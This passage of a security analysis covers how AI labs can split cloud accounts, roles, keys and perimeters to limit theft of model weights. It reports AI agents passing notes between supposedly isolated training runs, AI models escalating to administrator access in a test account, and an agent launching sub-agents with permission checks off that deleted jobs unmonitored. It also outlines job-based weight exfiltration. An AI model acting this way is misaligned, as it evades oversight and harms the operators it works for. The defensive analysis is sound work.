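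If the lab instead lets each run assume a general reading role in the previous run's account, and that role can assume the one before it, the permissions form a chain. A thief who gets into the fifth run can reach all five accounts. The added damage may be small, since the fifth run has the best version of the model, but the older accounts may also hold other things, such as datasets. The lab also can't close any account that a later run still reads from.

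A common store is more convenient. Each run copies its last checkpoint there before its account closes, and later runs, evaluation jobs and serving machines all read from it. Separate accounts for each run then isolate only the intermediate checkpoints, most of which have little value after the run, while the finished version of every model is in one store that many identities can read.

A careful lab can limit who reads the store by letting each run add files but read only the checkpoint it starts from, and by restricting evaluation and serving identities in the same way. A thief with one run's identity would then get at most one finished model. The store's administrators could still read every model, and the protection would come from permissions inside the storage account, so the run accounts would add little. AWS has seen central storage cause trouble for existing customers, some of whom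 put their data in one account and region to keep the number of accounts down and then have difficulty governing it.

Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave each training or evaluation run its own containers (isolated software environments) rather than its own account. The containers were meant to get software packages from internal stores, including one that ran on a product called Artifactory, and many of the runs used the same credential for it. In May 2026 an AI agent in one training run couldn't get a file it needed and left a note in Artifactory asking for it. Agents in other runs found notes of this kind and began leaving their own, so messages passed between runs that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. The store held software packages rather than checkpoints, but a checkpoint store that every run can both read and write would connect the runs in the same way, and weights could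 pass between them.

### Combining splits

A lab can apply several splits at once, and the number of accounts multiplies.

| Combined split | Calculation | Accounts in the example lab |
|---|---|---|
| Model by environment | 4 × 3 | 12 |
| Team by environment | 6 × 3 | 18 |
| Team by model | 6 × 4 | 24 |
| Team by model by environment | 6 × 4 × 3 | 72 |
| Frontier or other model, by environment | 2 × 3 | 6 |

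These are upper limits, because some combinations never occur. Suppose two teams work on the frontier model, all six teams use the base model, and each of the other two models belongs to one team. The team-by-model split then needs 2 + 6 + 1 + 1 = 10 accounts instead of 24, and adding environments brings it to 30 instead of 72. Each time a team starts using another model, the total rises by up to three accounts.

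The last row of the table shows an uneven split, in which the lab separates the frontier model from everything else and divides both by environment. With six accounts, the lab gets the most important boundary, the one around the frontier model, which holds 80% of the value. It also keeps research apart from serving. Going to 12 accounts only separates the three smaller models from one another, and together they hold 20% of the value. For most labs with one dominant model, about six accounts is probably a better starting point than the full model-by-environment grid. A lab with several models of similar value has less reason to treat one of them differently.

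Google Cloud's blueprint for large organizations combines splits in a similar way. It names each project after an environment and a workload, and adds one project for secrets and another for encryption keys in each environment. This would add 6 projects to the example lab's 12 model-by-environment projects, for a total of 18. In the research environment, four projects would hold weights, but a single project would hold the keys that protect them. A person who could decrypt with every key in that project would still need permission to fetch each model's files, but the encryption would no longer help separate the four models. To prevent this, the lab could grant decryption one key at a time, or give each of the 12 projects its own key project, which would bring the total to 27.

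On Google Cloud the order of the levels matters too, because a role on a folder also applies to every project inside it. Suppose the lab has a separate project for each of its four models in each of three environments, 12 in total. If the top folders are environments, a researcher who can read the research folder can read all four models' research checkpoints. If the top folders are models, a researcher who can read a small model's folder can read all three copies of that model but nothing of the frontier model. Google Cloud notes that most organizations mix designs, and advises them to start with the one that affects policies and access most. For weights, that is probably the split by model.

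If a lab's top-level folders are already split by environment, it can use a Google Cloud deny policy to stop everyone outside the frontier group from reading the frontier projects. Google Cloud checks deny policies before any policy that allows access, so the block applies whatever roles people have on the folders above. On AWS, the equivalent folders don't give people access, so their order matters less for theft, though it still affects which organization-wide restrictions apply to each account.

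### What the cloud providers recommend

AWS advises customers to put one workload, or a small set of closely related workloads, in each production account. It defines a workload as a set of components that together deliver business value, such as a shopping website or an analytics platform, usually at the level of detail that business and technology leaders discuss. A deployed model fits this definition well, while a training run is too small and a research environment is probably too big. If a lab applies the advice to research as well as production, the closest match is a separate account for each model in each environment.

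In older advice, AWS recommended splitting more finely, with one account for each service in each region (a group of data centers in one part of the world). If the example lab did this in three regions, its five shared services alone would need 15 accounts. The main purpose is to contain outages, so that a faulty update or an exhausted quota in one region leaves the others working. Splitting by region protects less against theft, particularly if the lab keeps a copy of the weights in every region and people log in to all the accounts through the same identity provider. Microsoft recommends against a separate subscription for each region unless the customer has specific reasons, such as data that must stay in one country or a need for more quota.

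Microsoft treats a subscription as a unit of management, policy and scale. It recommends separate subscriptions for large specialized workloads such as high-performance computing, which includes AI training. It also warns against "a rigid subscription model", since some applications can share a subscription and others need their own. Google Cloud also sees no single best hierarchy and offers three designs, organized by environment, by region or subsidiary, and by accountable product team. None is organized by data sensitivity.

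The reasons behind the advice matter as much as the advice, because a lab worried about theft can ignore some of them.

| Recommendation | Main reasons given | Outages or theft |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated accounts for sensitive data (AWS) | Fewer people and programs can touch the data | Theft |
| Production apart from other environments (AWS) | Different rules, and less risk of exposing production data | Both |
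| Separate production accounts for different owners (AWS) | Simpler access and approvals, and misconfigurations affect less | Both |
| Workloads spread over several accounts (AWS) | Each account has its own quotas and limits on requests | Outages |
| Separate subscriptions for high-performance computing (Microsoft) | Large workloads run into subscription limits | Outages |
| Separate policies for each environment (Google Cloud) | Stricter security and access rules in production | Mostly theft |

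A misconfiguration can shut down a service or open a storage bucket to the public. But a boundary that works well against outages may do little against theft. For example, moving training into its own subscription, as Microsoft suggests, keeps it from using up limits shared with other work, but if the same researchers have the same permissions in the new subscription as in the old one, a stolen login gives an attacker just as much access.

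AWS's *Guidance for Workload Isolation on AWS* deals more directly with intruders, presenting isolation as a way to limit the damage from vulnerabilities and threats. It recommends grouping accounts that have similar security, network and access requirements. Under this guidance, the example lab would probably put the frontier model's research and evaluation accounts in one group, since both need the strictest rules, and the small models' accounts in another.

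AWS also describes a boundary above the account, called an organization. It advises most customers to have one organization for production and one for testing. It allows exceptions, such as for government customers with classified data, because an organization's administrators can see the account names, billing data and activity logs of all its accounts. A lab could likewise put its frontier model in an organization of its own, out of reach of the administrators who run everything else. It would then have to keep its policies consistent across two organizations, which AWS warns takes extra work.

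AWS says customers can use too few accounts or too many. Some run many workloads in a few accounts and hit quotas they didn't realize the workloads shared. Others spread one workload over so many accounts that the complexity contributes to security incidents and outages. AWS gives no figures for either problem, and it considers anything from a few accounts to thousands reasonable, depending on the customer.

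### What AI labs have published

AI labs publish very little about how they divide their cloud accounts. OpenAI and Anthropic have described their security in general terms but have not said how many accounts they have or what each is for.

OpenAI said in August 2026 that, after the Hugging Face incident, it had begun raising baseline protection for all its research clusters and adding stricter controls for work it considers high-risk or untrusted. Model-generated code in that category must run inside virtual machines, with one set of network restrictions around the sandbox and another around the cluster. These controls are meant to leave even an intruder who takes over a whole cluster few ways out of it.

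OpenAI sets how strict its controls are partly by model and partly by activity. The strictest level applies to any workload involving Astra, then an upcoming model that OpenAI thought might have critical hacking abilities. It also applies to cybersecurity work with any other model. This is in effect a split by risk, which needs only one compartment per risk level. The example lab could do the same with two levels, one for the frontier model and any dangerous testing and one for everything else.

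OpenAI designed these controls mainly to contain AI agents and untrusted code. Strict limits on network traffic would also make it harder for a human thief to copy weights out. The controls don't reduce the number of people who can read the weights. OpenAI hasn't explained whether each level has its own subscriptions.

In May 2025, Anthropic published a report on ASL-3, the security standard it adopted to protect weights against most attackers, though not the most capable states. Anthropic restricts where employees can store sensitive data and divides its network into segments. An employee who needs access to weights has to authenticate with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access expires automatically. Anthropic could do all of this with one account or hundreds, because the approval applies to the request for weights, wherever the lab stores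 them.

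## Dividing access inside a single account

A lab can use permissions to separate its teams, models and runs within one account. The example lab could keep all four models in one account this way. Each run would have its own job identity, and only the identities that need a model could access its storage. Each model would also have its own encryption key and namespace (a named partition of a Kubernetes cluster). If all these permissions are correct, exposure is the same as with four accounts, because it depends on who can read each model. The case for separate accounts therefore depends on how often permissions are wrong and how much a single mistake exposes.

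### How a job gets access to one model

Suppose an evaluation job on AWS needs to read one of the lab's small models. The lab first creates a role that can read only that model's checkpoints. It then links the role to a service account, which is the identity a program has within Kubernetes. The role's trust policy can shut out every other service account and namespace, as AWS's *Create IAM role with trust policy required by EKS Pod Identity* explains. (EKS is AWS's managed version of Kubernetes.) AWS's *Understand how EKS Pod Identity works* describes most of what happens next:

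1. The job starts in a pod, the unit in which Kubernetes runs programs, under the chosen service account. EKS gives the pod a token that expires after 24 hours and the address of a local agent.
2. Kubernetes picks a machine for the pod. The agent on that machine exchanges the token for temporary credentials with the role's permissions.
3. The AWS software library inside the job contacts the agent and collects the credentials.
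4. The job requests a checkpoint. AWS checks the role's policy and the storage bucket's policy, and if the lab encrypted the checkpoint with its own key, AWS also checks that the role may use the key.

The job never holds a permanent key, so a thief who copies its credentials can use them only until they expire. But Datadog Security Labs notes that any pod running under the service account gets the role's permissions, including one that a thief submits.

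The narrow role also doesn't replace credentials a job already has. AWS's libraries look for credentials in a fixed order and stop at the first valid ones. If someone left an old access key in a place the library checks before the role, the job keeps using that key, however broad its permissions are.

Giving each run its own role is practical for large runs but not for small jobs. AWS's *Session policies for Amazon EKS Pod Identity* gives a quota of 5,000 roles per account. If the example lab never deleted old roles, it would reach that quota in almost 14 years at 30 large runs a month, but in two and a half months at 2,000 smaller jobs a month.

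Many jobs can share one role and still have different permissions. EKS labels each job's credentials with its cluster, namespace, service account and pod, and a storage rule can allow a job to read a checkpoint only if a label on the checkpoint matches one on the job's credentials. AWS's sample rule matches on the cluster's name, so every job in a cluster could read the same files. To keep models apart within a cluster, the lab would have to match on the namespace instead and stop researchers from relabeling checkpoints.

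The alternative is a session policy, which limits a job to what both the policy and the shared role allow. The policy can't exceed 2,048 characters, and a lab can't combine it with the labels. The shared role must still allow everything any of the jobs needs, so anyone who can remove the session policy gets all of that access.

Google Cloud's procedure is similar. Software on each machine obtains a signed token that identifies the job's service account and exchanges it for an access token, which lasts an hour by default. The lab can give that service account read access to a single bucket.

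By default, Google Cloud's managed Kubernetes service, GKE, does not distinguish between clusters in the same project if their namespaces and service accounts have the same names. Google Cloud's *About Workload Identity Federation for GKE* calls this "identity sameness". If a team set up a second cluster and copied the names that the frontier model's jobs use, its own jobs could read the frontier weights. Google Cloud recommends separate projects or distinct names. Distinct names prevent accidents, but they don't stop an intruder who can create a namespace in another cluster. A lab that stays in one project should therefore grant access to the weights only to a specific cluster, which Google Cloud also supports.

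### Storage rules and encryption keys

A bucket policy that allows the job's role does not keep out researchers in the same account whose own policies let them read every bucket. To admit only the job, the bucket policy has to explicitly deny everyone else, because an explicit denial overrides any permission, according to AWS's *Policy evaluation logic*.

Encryption keys follow a stricter rule. By default, AWS gives nobody access to a key, not even its creator, and a researcher's own policy can't grant access unless the key's policy allows it. A key can therefore be a second safeguard for a bucket's files. AWS points out that if the team managing the bucket opens it to the wrong people by mistake, those people still can't decrypt the files unless the team managing the key also gives them access. If the example lab used a separate key for each model, it would have four keys.

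The default settings weaken this. According to AWS's *Default key policy*, the policy that AWS attaches to a new key lets the account's ordinary permission policies grant access to it. A researcher's policy that allows all actions on all resources then grants access to both the bucket and the key. The lab can remove that part of the key policy and name the job's role instead, but the default exists partly to keep customers from losing control of their keys. The lab would therefore have to name at least one administrator who can change the key's policy, and a thief with that person's login could change it too.

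### Namespaces

Kubernetes lets a lab set permissions, quotas and network rules for each namespace, so it could let researchers on a small model start jobs only in that model's namespace. AWS's *Tenant Isolation* calls this a soft division and the cluster the only strong boundary in Kubernetes. By default, jobs from different namespaces can run on the same machine and contact each other over the network. An intruder who takes over one machine can read the secrets and storage attached to every job on it, and can impersonate the machine to the rest of the cluster. A credential that controls the whole cluster gives access to every namespace.

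Sharing machines is probably a smaller problem for large training runs, which tend to fill whole machines, than for the example lab's 2,000 smaller jobs. The lab could reserve some machines for frontier jobs, so that a small-model job never runs beside one. It could also give the frontier model its own cluster in the same account. The machines would then be well separated, but the checkpoints' protection would still depend on the account's storage and key permissions.

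### What an account boundary adds

The argument for putting models in separate AWS accounts, even when a lab has careful permissions, has three premises:

1. Inside one account, a permission on either side is usually enough, so one careless policy with an asterisk can open several models.
2. An account's administrators can rewrite its policies, including the denials and key policies that keep the models apart.
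3. Between accounts, both sides have to allow a request, and the administrators of one account can't rewrite the other's policies.

If these claims are true, one stolen administrator login can undo every division inside an account, and one careless wildcard can undo any division that lacks an explicit denial or a strict key policy. Neither alone is enough to get from one account into another.

| What goes wrong | Four models in one account | One account per model |
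|---|---|---|
| A role's policy allows all actions on all resources | The role can read every model without stricter rules of its own | The role can read at most the model in its own account |
| A thief becomes administrator of the account | All four models | One model |
| A bucket's policy admits everyone in another account | No effect on the other three models | Any role there with a storage wildcard can read that bucket |
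| A thief becomes administrator of the whole organization | All four models | All four models |

A lab can reduce both dangers without adding accounts. On AWS it can attach a permissions boundary to each role, which caps what the role can do even if its other policies contain wildcards. Organization-wide policies can also restrict the account's administrators, for example by forbidding everyone except the frontier job's role to read the frontier bucket. Administrators could still act as that role by starting a job under it or editing its trust policy, so the lab would have to block these and any other ways of acting as the role. It therefore takes several rules to get what a separate account provides by default.

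The main objection is that people are careless with cross-account grants too. AWS allows a bucket's policy to name an entire account, which is quicker than naming one role but lets the other account's administrators decide who gets access. Any role there with wildcard storage permissions can then read the bucket, as if the two accounts were one. The full-access role that AWS creates in new accounts by default is another grant that people overlook.

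How much protection remains depends on whether mistakes in role permissions and bucket policies occur together. Suppose 10% of roles have a storage wildcard and 10% of buckets admit an entire neighboring account. If the mistakes are independent, a given role can read a given bucket in the next account 1% of the time, compared with 10% inside one account without denials. But an engineer trying to fix a broken job may loosen both the role and the bucket policy at the same time. If a wildcard always comes with an open bucket, the rate is 10% with or without the account boundary.

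The account boundary still has one advantage that doesn't depend on careful engineers. Roles in other accounts have no access unless somebody grants it, and a reviewer can see which outside accounts or roles the frontier account trusts by reading that account's own policies in one place. In a shared account, the reviewer has to check every role's policy for wildcards, and new roles appear every day.

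### How fine permissions hold up in practice

*Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026) measures how far the permissions developers grant their programs exceed what those programs need. It covers 789 applications, containing 1,293 functions, from public GitHub repositories with at least 10 stars. All were built on AWS Lambda, a service that runs small programs on demand. The paper's tool, PrivLess, reads an application's source code to find its calls to AWS services, looks up the smallest set of permissions those calls need, and compares that set with what the developers granted.

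| | Granted | Needed |
|---|---|---|
| All 789 applications together | 538,390 | 1,896 |
| Mean per application | 683 | 2.4 |
| Median per application | 9 | 1 |

PrivLess found excess permissions in 376 applications, or 47.7%. The 184 applications with a wildcard in their permitted actions account for about 98% of all permissions granted, so the totals make the typical application look worse than it is. Applications without wildcards averaged about 15 permissions.

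The figures on resources matter more for weight theft, because an application that can only read files can still copy everything in an account if its permission covers all buckets. In the sample, 354 applications (45%) had a policy that applied to every resource, although this may be harmless for some AWS actions. Yeboah-Duako and Datta link such policies to the Capital One breach, in which wildcards exposed more than 700 storage buckets.

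The study is also relevant to whether each run should have its own job identity. The 699 applications whose functions all shared one policy had an average of 739 permissions. Only 52 applications gave each function its own policy, and these averaged 23 permissions. Developers who write separate policies are probably more careful, so the policies may not explain the whole gap. Even those 52 applications did not need 41% of their permissions.

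PrivLess can miss calls made through third-party libraries, so it may overstate how many permissions are unnecessary. The researchers tested its reduced permissions on five applications, one of which failed to deploy, and found that the reduction broke one function.

The problem is probably smaller at a frontier lab than in these results. Many of the applications are small projects, presumably without security staff, while a lab has people whose job is to protect its weights. A training job also needs only simple access, mainly to read a starting checkpoint and a dataset and write new checkpoints, so a platform team can write one good template and use it for every run.

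Researchers at a lab have the same reasons to ask for broad permissions, though, because a job that fails for lack of access wastes time on expensive machines. The example lab also has about 90 large runs active at once, so if each run's role had a 1% chance of a storage wildcard, the chance that at least one active role had it would be about 60%. In a single account without denials, that role could read all four models' buckets. A template would make such errors rarer, but an error in the template would affect every run.

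Besides exploiting a wildcard, an intruder can get past permissions by combining smaller mistakes to become an administrator. Tracebit, a company that sells decoy resources for catching intruders, built an AWS account to measure how often AI models manage this, and published the results in *Context Bombs* (July 2026). The account had about 300 resources, including storage, databases, machines and secrets, with names and settings meant to resemble a company's production systems. Tracebit added misconfigurations that opened ten attack routes. In one, an intruder could edit a permission policy and use it to give a role administrator access.

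The attackers were five AI models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each started with an access key for an identity with few permissions, and Tracebit told it to explore the account and do as much as it could without destroying anything. In runs without decoys, the models reached full administrator access 57% of the time on average.

That rate applies to an account with known holes, and a well-run lab's account should have fewer. Tracebit also sells the defense it was testing, so it had a reason to make the attacks look serious. But an attacker needs only one working route, and these models found one without human help.

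Suppose a researcher can read only the three small models, which hold 20% of the value. If all four models share an account and a thief with this researcher's login becomes administrator 57% of the time, average exposure is 0.43 × 0.2 + 0.57 × 1, or about 0.66. If the lab has closed most of the routes to administrator access and the rate is 5%, exposure is 0.24. With the frontier model in its own account and no route into it, exposure is 0.2 at either rate. Separating the frontier model therefore reduces exposure a lot if the shared account is badly configured and fairly little if it is well configured, and a lab may not know which is the case.

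### Perimeters around several projects

On Google Cloud, a role on a folder extends to every project inside it, so separate projects don't give a lab the two-sided check that separate AWS accounts do. Google Cloud also has a boundary called a service perimeter, which can enclose several projects and which Google describes as independent of identity permissions. Projects inside a perimeter can use each other's storage and other Google services with the usual permissions, but by default a request that crosses the perimeter fails even if the caller has permission.

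With a perimeter in place, Google Cloud refuses a request made with a stolen credential from an outside network. If an administrator accidentally makes a bucket public, outsiders still can't read it. The perimeter also blocks copying from a bucket inside it to a bucket outside, which a filter on the lab's internet connection would miss.

The example lab could put the frontier model's three projects in one perimeter and the other nine in another. Then a job in the small-model projects could not read the frontier bucket, even if someone had given it a role on the folder that contains all twelve. By default, administrators manage perimeters at the organization level, so a thief who took over one project could not remove the perimeter around it.

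Inside a perimeter, access depends on permissions again. A thief who gets onto a frontier machine, or submits a frontier job with a stolen login, is already inside and can read whatever that machine or job can. A perimeter also doesn't block traffic to internet services Google doesn't run, so the lab needs its own network rules to stop a thief inside from sending weights to them.

Exceptions weaken perimeters, much as careless grants weaken accounts. If the six teams need to fine-tune the frontier model from the small-model projects, the lab has to allow some access across the perimeter. It could write a rule that admits particular identities from particular sources, or connect the two groups with a perimeter bridge, which works in both directions and gives the projects on each side equal access. A bridge would be easier to set up, but any project on it could then reach the frontier weights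 if its permissions allowed, so the narrow rule is better. Google Cloud's perimeters also can't control crossings by the federated identities that GKE jobs use, so a job that needs to read from another perimeter has to act as a Google service account instead.

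## What a stolen researcher credential can reach under each split

A perimeter can block a stolen login from an unknown network, but not a thief working from the researcher's own laptop. What that thief can reach depends on which accounts the lab has assigned to the researcher, which jobs the researcher can start, and how fast data can leave.

### From the laptop to the weights

If malware infects the laptop of a researcher at the example lab, the thief may not need the cloud. Some researchers still kept weights on their own machines in 2025, according to *Security* (Thiergart, 2025), a talk on protecting data centers and model weights. Splitting cloud accounts, however finely, does not protect those copies.

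If the laptop holds no weights, the thief targets the login session. After a researcher signs in, the browser keeps a session token, which shows that the researcher has already passed the login checks. A physical security key stops a fake login page from capturing a usable login, but the cloud issues the token after the key has been checked, so a thief whose malware copies the token can use it without the key.

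The thief uses the token to open the single sign-on page and picks each assigned role in turn. For each one, the thief lists the storage visible to that role and tries to read a file. If a role can't read any weights, the thief checks whether it can start jobs or open sessions on machines. A script could do all of this in minutes.

An AI agent working under a researcher's login can reach everything the researcher can. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes how an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic learned of this from the missing jobs because its monitoring didn't cover those agents. It thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs. A thief who hijacked such an agent by feeding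 it malicious instructions would have had the employee's access without stealing a token.

Several controls make a copied token less useful. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that only approved company devices can sign in to systems that hold weights, and that privileged cloud identities have to sign in again every hour. It also rejects operations on sensitive resources from outside approved network locations, so a stolen token doesn't work on the thief's own computers. The thief has to act through the researcher's laptop while the session is live, which is harder and riskier. But in one hour at 10 gigabits per second, the thief could still copy 4.5 terabytes.

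### Reach under each split

An attacker with a stolen login can reach everything that any of the researcher's current assignments allows. That often means everything the researcher was ever assigned, because people ask for access when they need it and seldom ask to have it removed.

To compare the splits, suppose the example lab has six teams of 20. Two teams work on the frontier model, which holds 80% of the value. Two others each have their own small model, worth 5%. All six use the base model, worth 10%. A researcher who can start a job that reads a model counts as a reader of that model. The table shows the exposure from one stolen login and leaves out shared services.

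| Arrangement | Frontier teams (40 people) | Teams with a small model (40) | Other teams (40) | Average | Average with 20 leftover assignments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By environment | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| By team | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| By model | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| By training run | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| Frontier or other model, by environment | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
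| One account with job identities | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.52 |

Splitting by environment doesn't limit which models' checkpoints a stolen researcher credential can reach, because all four models have checkpoints in the research account and every researcher works there. The lab could add permissions inside that account, but the protection would then come from those permissions rather than the split.

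The team and model splits come out the same because each team needs access to every model it uses, whichever account holds it.

The figure for training runs holds only if each run reads just its own starting checkpoint and each researcher works on one run at a time. If every run can read a common store of finished models, the average goes back to 1.00. Even if both conditions hold, the lab would have to keep hundreds of accounts open to lower the average from 0.38 to 0.35.

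The figure for the single account assumes its permissions are set correctly. If a thief has a 5% chance of becoming the account's administrator, the average rises to 0.41. At the 57% rate from Tracebit's test, it would be 0.73.

The last column assumes that 20 people from the other four teams still have their assignments from when they worked on the frontier model. This raises average exposure by 0.13 under nearly every split, which is more than the reduction from moving from the six-account arrangement to a full split by model. When a lab closes a run's account, it also removes any leftover assignments to it. A lab with any other split can get the same benefit by giving every assignment an end date.

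### Standing access and access on request

With standing access, a researcher can read the weights at any time, and so can anyone who has the researcher's session. If access is granted on request instead, someone must approve each request, and the permission expires after a set period.

If each of the 40 frontier researchers needs to read the weights directly on one working day a week, a thief who holds one of their sessions for a random working hour has a one in five chance of finding an open grant. With such a thief, the chance that a login stolen at random from the whole lab leads to the loss of the frontier model falls from 33% to about 7%. The chance is still 33% if the thief stays on the laptop for a week, because a grant will probably be open at some point.

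A thief can also file a request. The approver sees a colleague's name and a plausible reason, so the protection depends on how carefully approvers check. If each approver lets through one false request in five and they judge independently, requiring two approvals lets through one in 25. Two people who read the same ticket probably make the same mistakes, so the real rate is likely higher. An approver who contacts the researcher by another route, such as a phone call, adds much more protection than one who only reads the ticket.

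In 2024, OpenAI's AccessManager service could apply strict or loose approval rules depending on the resource. When somebody searched for a resource, GPT-4 suggested a suitable role so that people would rely less on broad, generic ones. Human approvers could catch a wrong suggestion. OpenAI also said that research sometimes needs exceptions to the rules, with other controls to compensate. Someone who steals a researcher's login gets those exceptions too, so a lab has to count them when it measures what a stolen login can reach.

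Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) requires a physical key for each request for weights, which makes a stolen session less useful because malware can't physically touch the key. The thief has to wait for the researcher to make a genuine request or trick the researcher into approving a false one. Anthropic says it aims to make it less likely that compromising any one user account will expose weights.

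### Access through a job

Some researchers have no permission to read a model's files but can start jobs that do. A lab might set this up for its evaluation staff, so that they can test the frontier model without being able to copy it. With a stolen login from one of them, a thief could copy it anyway:

1. The thief submits an evaluation job under the researcher's cluster role.
2. The scheduler starts the job under the evaluation job identity, which can read the frontier checkpoints.
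3. The thief's code loads a checkpoint, as any evaluation would, and writes a second copy to a results folder that the researcher can open, or sends it out over the network.

Cloud permissions apply to the identity that makes a request, regardless of what code sends it, so whoever chooses a job's code can do whatever the job's identity can do. If an attacker used a job this way to read the weights, the storage logs would show the usual job identity reading the usual file.

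One remedy is to let the frontier job identities run only software that the lab's build system made from code a second person had approved. The approval also has to cover packages that the job downloads when it starts, and settings, because a changed output path can redirect a checkpoint. The lab would also have to stop people from opening a session inside a running job. Anthropic requires additional reviews of some changes to its most sensitive code repositories, along with cryptographic signatures, and uses Claude to help with routine reviews. This kind of review suits production code much better than an experiment written that morning. The example lab could have someone read the code for all 30 large runs a month, but probably not for all 2,000 smaller jobs.

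The lab can also cut off jobs' access to the internet so that they can't send weights there. But a job still has to write its results somewhere a researcher can read them. Evaluation scores are small, so the lab could cap what each evaluation job writes to the results folder at 100 megabytes. A thief would then need 10,000 jobs to get 1 terabyte out, which is as many smaller jobs as the whole lab runs in five months. Training jobs write whole checkpoints, so the lab can't cap their output this way. It would have to let only other jobs, and not people, read the checkpoint store.

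The strongest remedy is to keep researchers' code away from the weights entirely. A service loads the model, and researchers send it prompts and get back text, scores or selected internal measurements. RAND points out that most uses of weights don't need flexible read access to the full files, and that weights are easier to protect behind interfaces designed to resist copying.

A case from April 2026 shows the difference. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labeling companies used a flaw to get an access key for Anthropic's models. The key worked for several weeks, and for about two of them it covered Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models at the time. Anthropic closed the route on the day it found out, and nobody took any weights. If the key had opened a storage bucket holding the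 weights, the contractors could have copied them in minutes.

Someone who can reach a model only through an interface can still distill an imitation from enough of its answers. Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful only if it uses roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and produces a real improvement on tasks Anthropic considers high-risk. A lab therefore needs to limit queries too, although an imitation is usually worth less than the original weights.

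If the example lab's 40 frontier researchers can all start jobs of their own design with unrestricted output, all 40 can copy the weights. That is twice RAND's cap of 20, even if the lab's permission list names only a handful of people.

### Limits on outbound volume

A limit on outbound traffic gives a lab more time to notice a theft. In 2025, Anthropic called its limits preliminary and said it expected to lower them over time until copying a model without detection became very difficult.

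The time needed is the size of the copy divided by the permitted rate. The right-hand column follows RAND's advice to assume that a compressed or partial copy might be a tenth of the full size.

| Limit on outbound traffic | Full copy (1 terabyte) | Reduced copy (100 gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 80 seconds |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2 hours 13 minutes | 13 minutes |
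| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days | 22 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 9 days |

A lab can also base its transfer limit on how fast it responds. If its staff can reliably notice and stop a theft within 30 minutes, a limit of about 440 megabits per second is just low enough to protect a 100-gigabyte copy of the weights. If they need a day, the limit has to be about 9 megabits per second. A slow response over a holiday weekend would call for an even lower limit. The limit does very little without monitoring, because a thief whom nobody notices can wait for the copy to finish.

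Splitting accounts can weaken a limit on outbound data. If the lab gives each account its own limit of 10 megabits per second, a thief whose login opens 12 accounts can send a piece of the file through each. The full copy then takes 18 hours instead of nine days. The lab should therefore apply the limit to the total leaving all its accounts, or at least to the total for each person and job identity.

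Separating environments lets the lab set a lower outbound limit on research, though it did not reduce what the stolen credential could reach. A serving system that sends customers a million tokens a second, at about four bytes each, needs 32 megabits per second for the text alone. A research cluster that returns scores and charts needs far less. If both share one network exit, the lab has to set the limit high enough for serving, and a thief in the research environment can use the spare bandwidth to send out weights.

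A limit on the lab's internet connection doesn't slow direct copies to another cloud customer's storage. Anthropic reports that it uses the cloud's policy controls to stop anyone from writing weights to storage outside its security perimeter.

### What stolen credentials reached in 2026

Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 business customers, had two break-ins in October 2026. Attackers used stolen credentials and unauthorized jobs to reach customers' data, including unfinished models. Neither break-in involved a frontier lab.

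On October 6, Fireworks discovered that somebody was using its internal credentials. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the company's bulletin, reports that the intruders accessed secrets stored for a small number of customers' evaluation jobs. Fireworks said at first that it had no sign of any loss of account or model data. A month later, it confirmed that the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts (Claims Journal, *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks*, 2026).

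The other break-in began on October 23 at an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) quotes the company's account of the next day, when the intruders went through the provider to reach the development machines, then ran an unauthorized workload that exposed more customer data. This is an actual case of the leak through a submitted job. The job could reach customers' data from the development machines, even though those machines shouldn't matter much to customers.

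Fireworks detected the intrusion on the same day. It then revoked credentials, removed excess permissions and moved some training jobs to an environment with additional network and storage protection. It also temporarily stopped customers from uploading and downloading datasets themselves for some services. Roughly the same measures would reduce what a stolen credential can reach at an AI lab, but Fireworks applied them after the loss.

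The intruders reached Fireworks' customers through credentials the customers had given it. Uber had built a separate cloud environment for its work with Fireworks. Its own security team managed the environment, according to Oversight Institute's *Uber Breach Reveals Third-Party Cloud Security Risks*, but the intruders used valid credentials and set off no alerts. They got names and driver's license data for 149,346 people. The separate environment probably kept them from the rest of Uber's data, but it did not protect the data inside it. A separate account for the frontier model would work the same way against a thief with the login of someone who works in it.

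*Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) describes how intruders used data that Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, had shared with Fireworks to tamper with Cursor's extension marketplace. Cursor had given Fireworks a key to a storage bucket that held records of its coding agents' work, and some of those records contained credentials that nobody had removed. The intruders used one of these credentials to replace Anthropic's Claude Code extension in the cache behind the marketplace with a malicious copy. The copy was available for about 11 hours on October 29, and *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026) reports that up to 5,000 developers were exposed.

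Cursor's permission lists would not have shown this route, because no role connected the bucket to the marketplace. A lab that measures blast radius from roles, job identities and machines therefore also has to search the files each identity can read for keys and tokens, especially training logs, notebooks and agent transcripts. One forgotten key to the frontier account in a shared log folder would let 120 people read the frontier model.

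Fireworks connected its break-ins to a wider series of attacks that Google's security teams described in early November. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) uses "LLMJacking" for attacks in which criminals hijack a company's access to AI models and resell it. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, responded to several of these attacks in 2026, in finance, retail, technology and transportation. Greig reports that the intruders were mainly after tokens and credentials, and that some groups specialized in breaking in, then handed over to others who sold the access.

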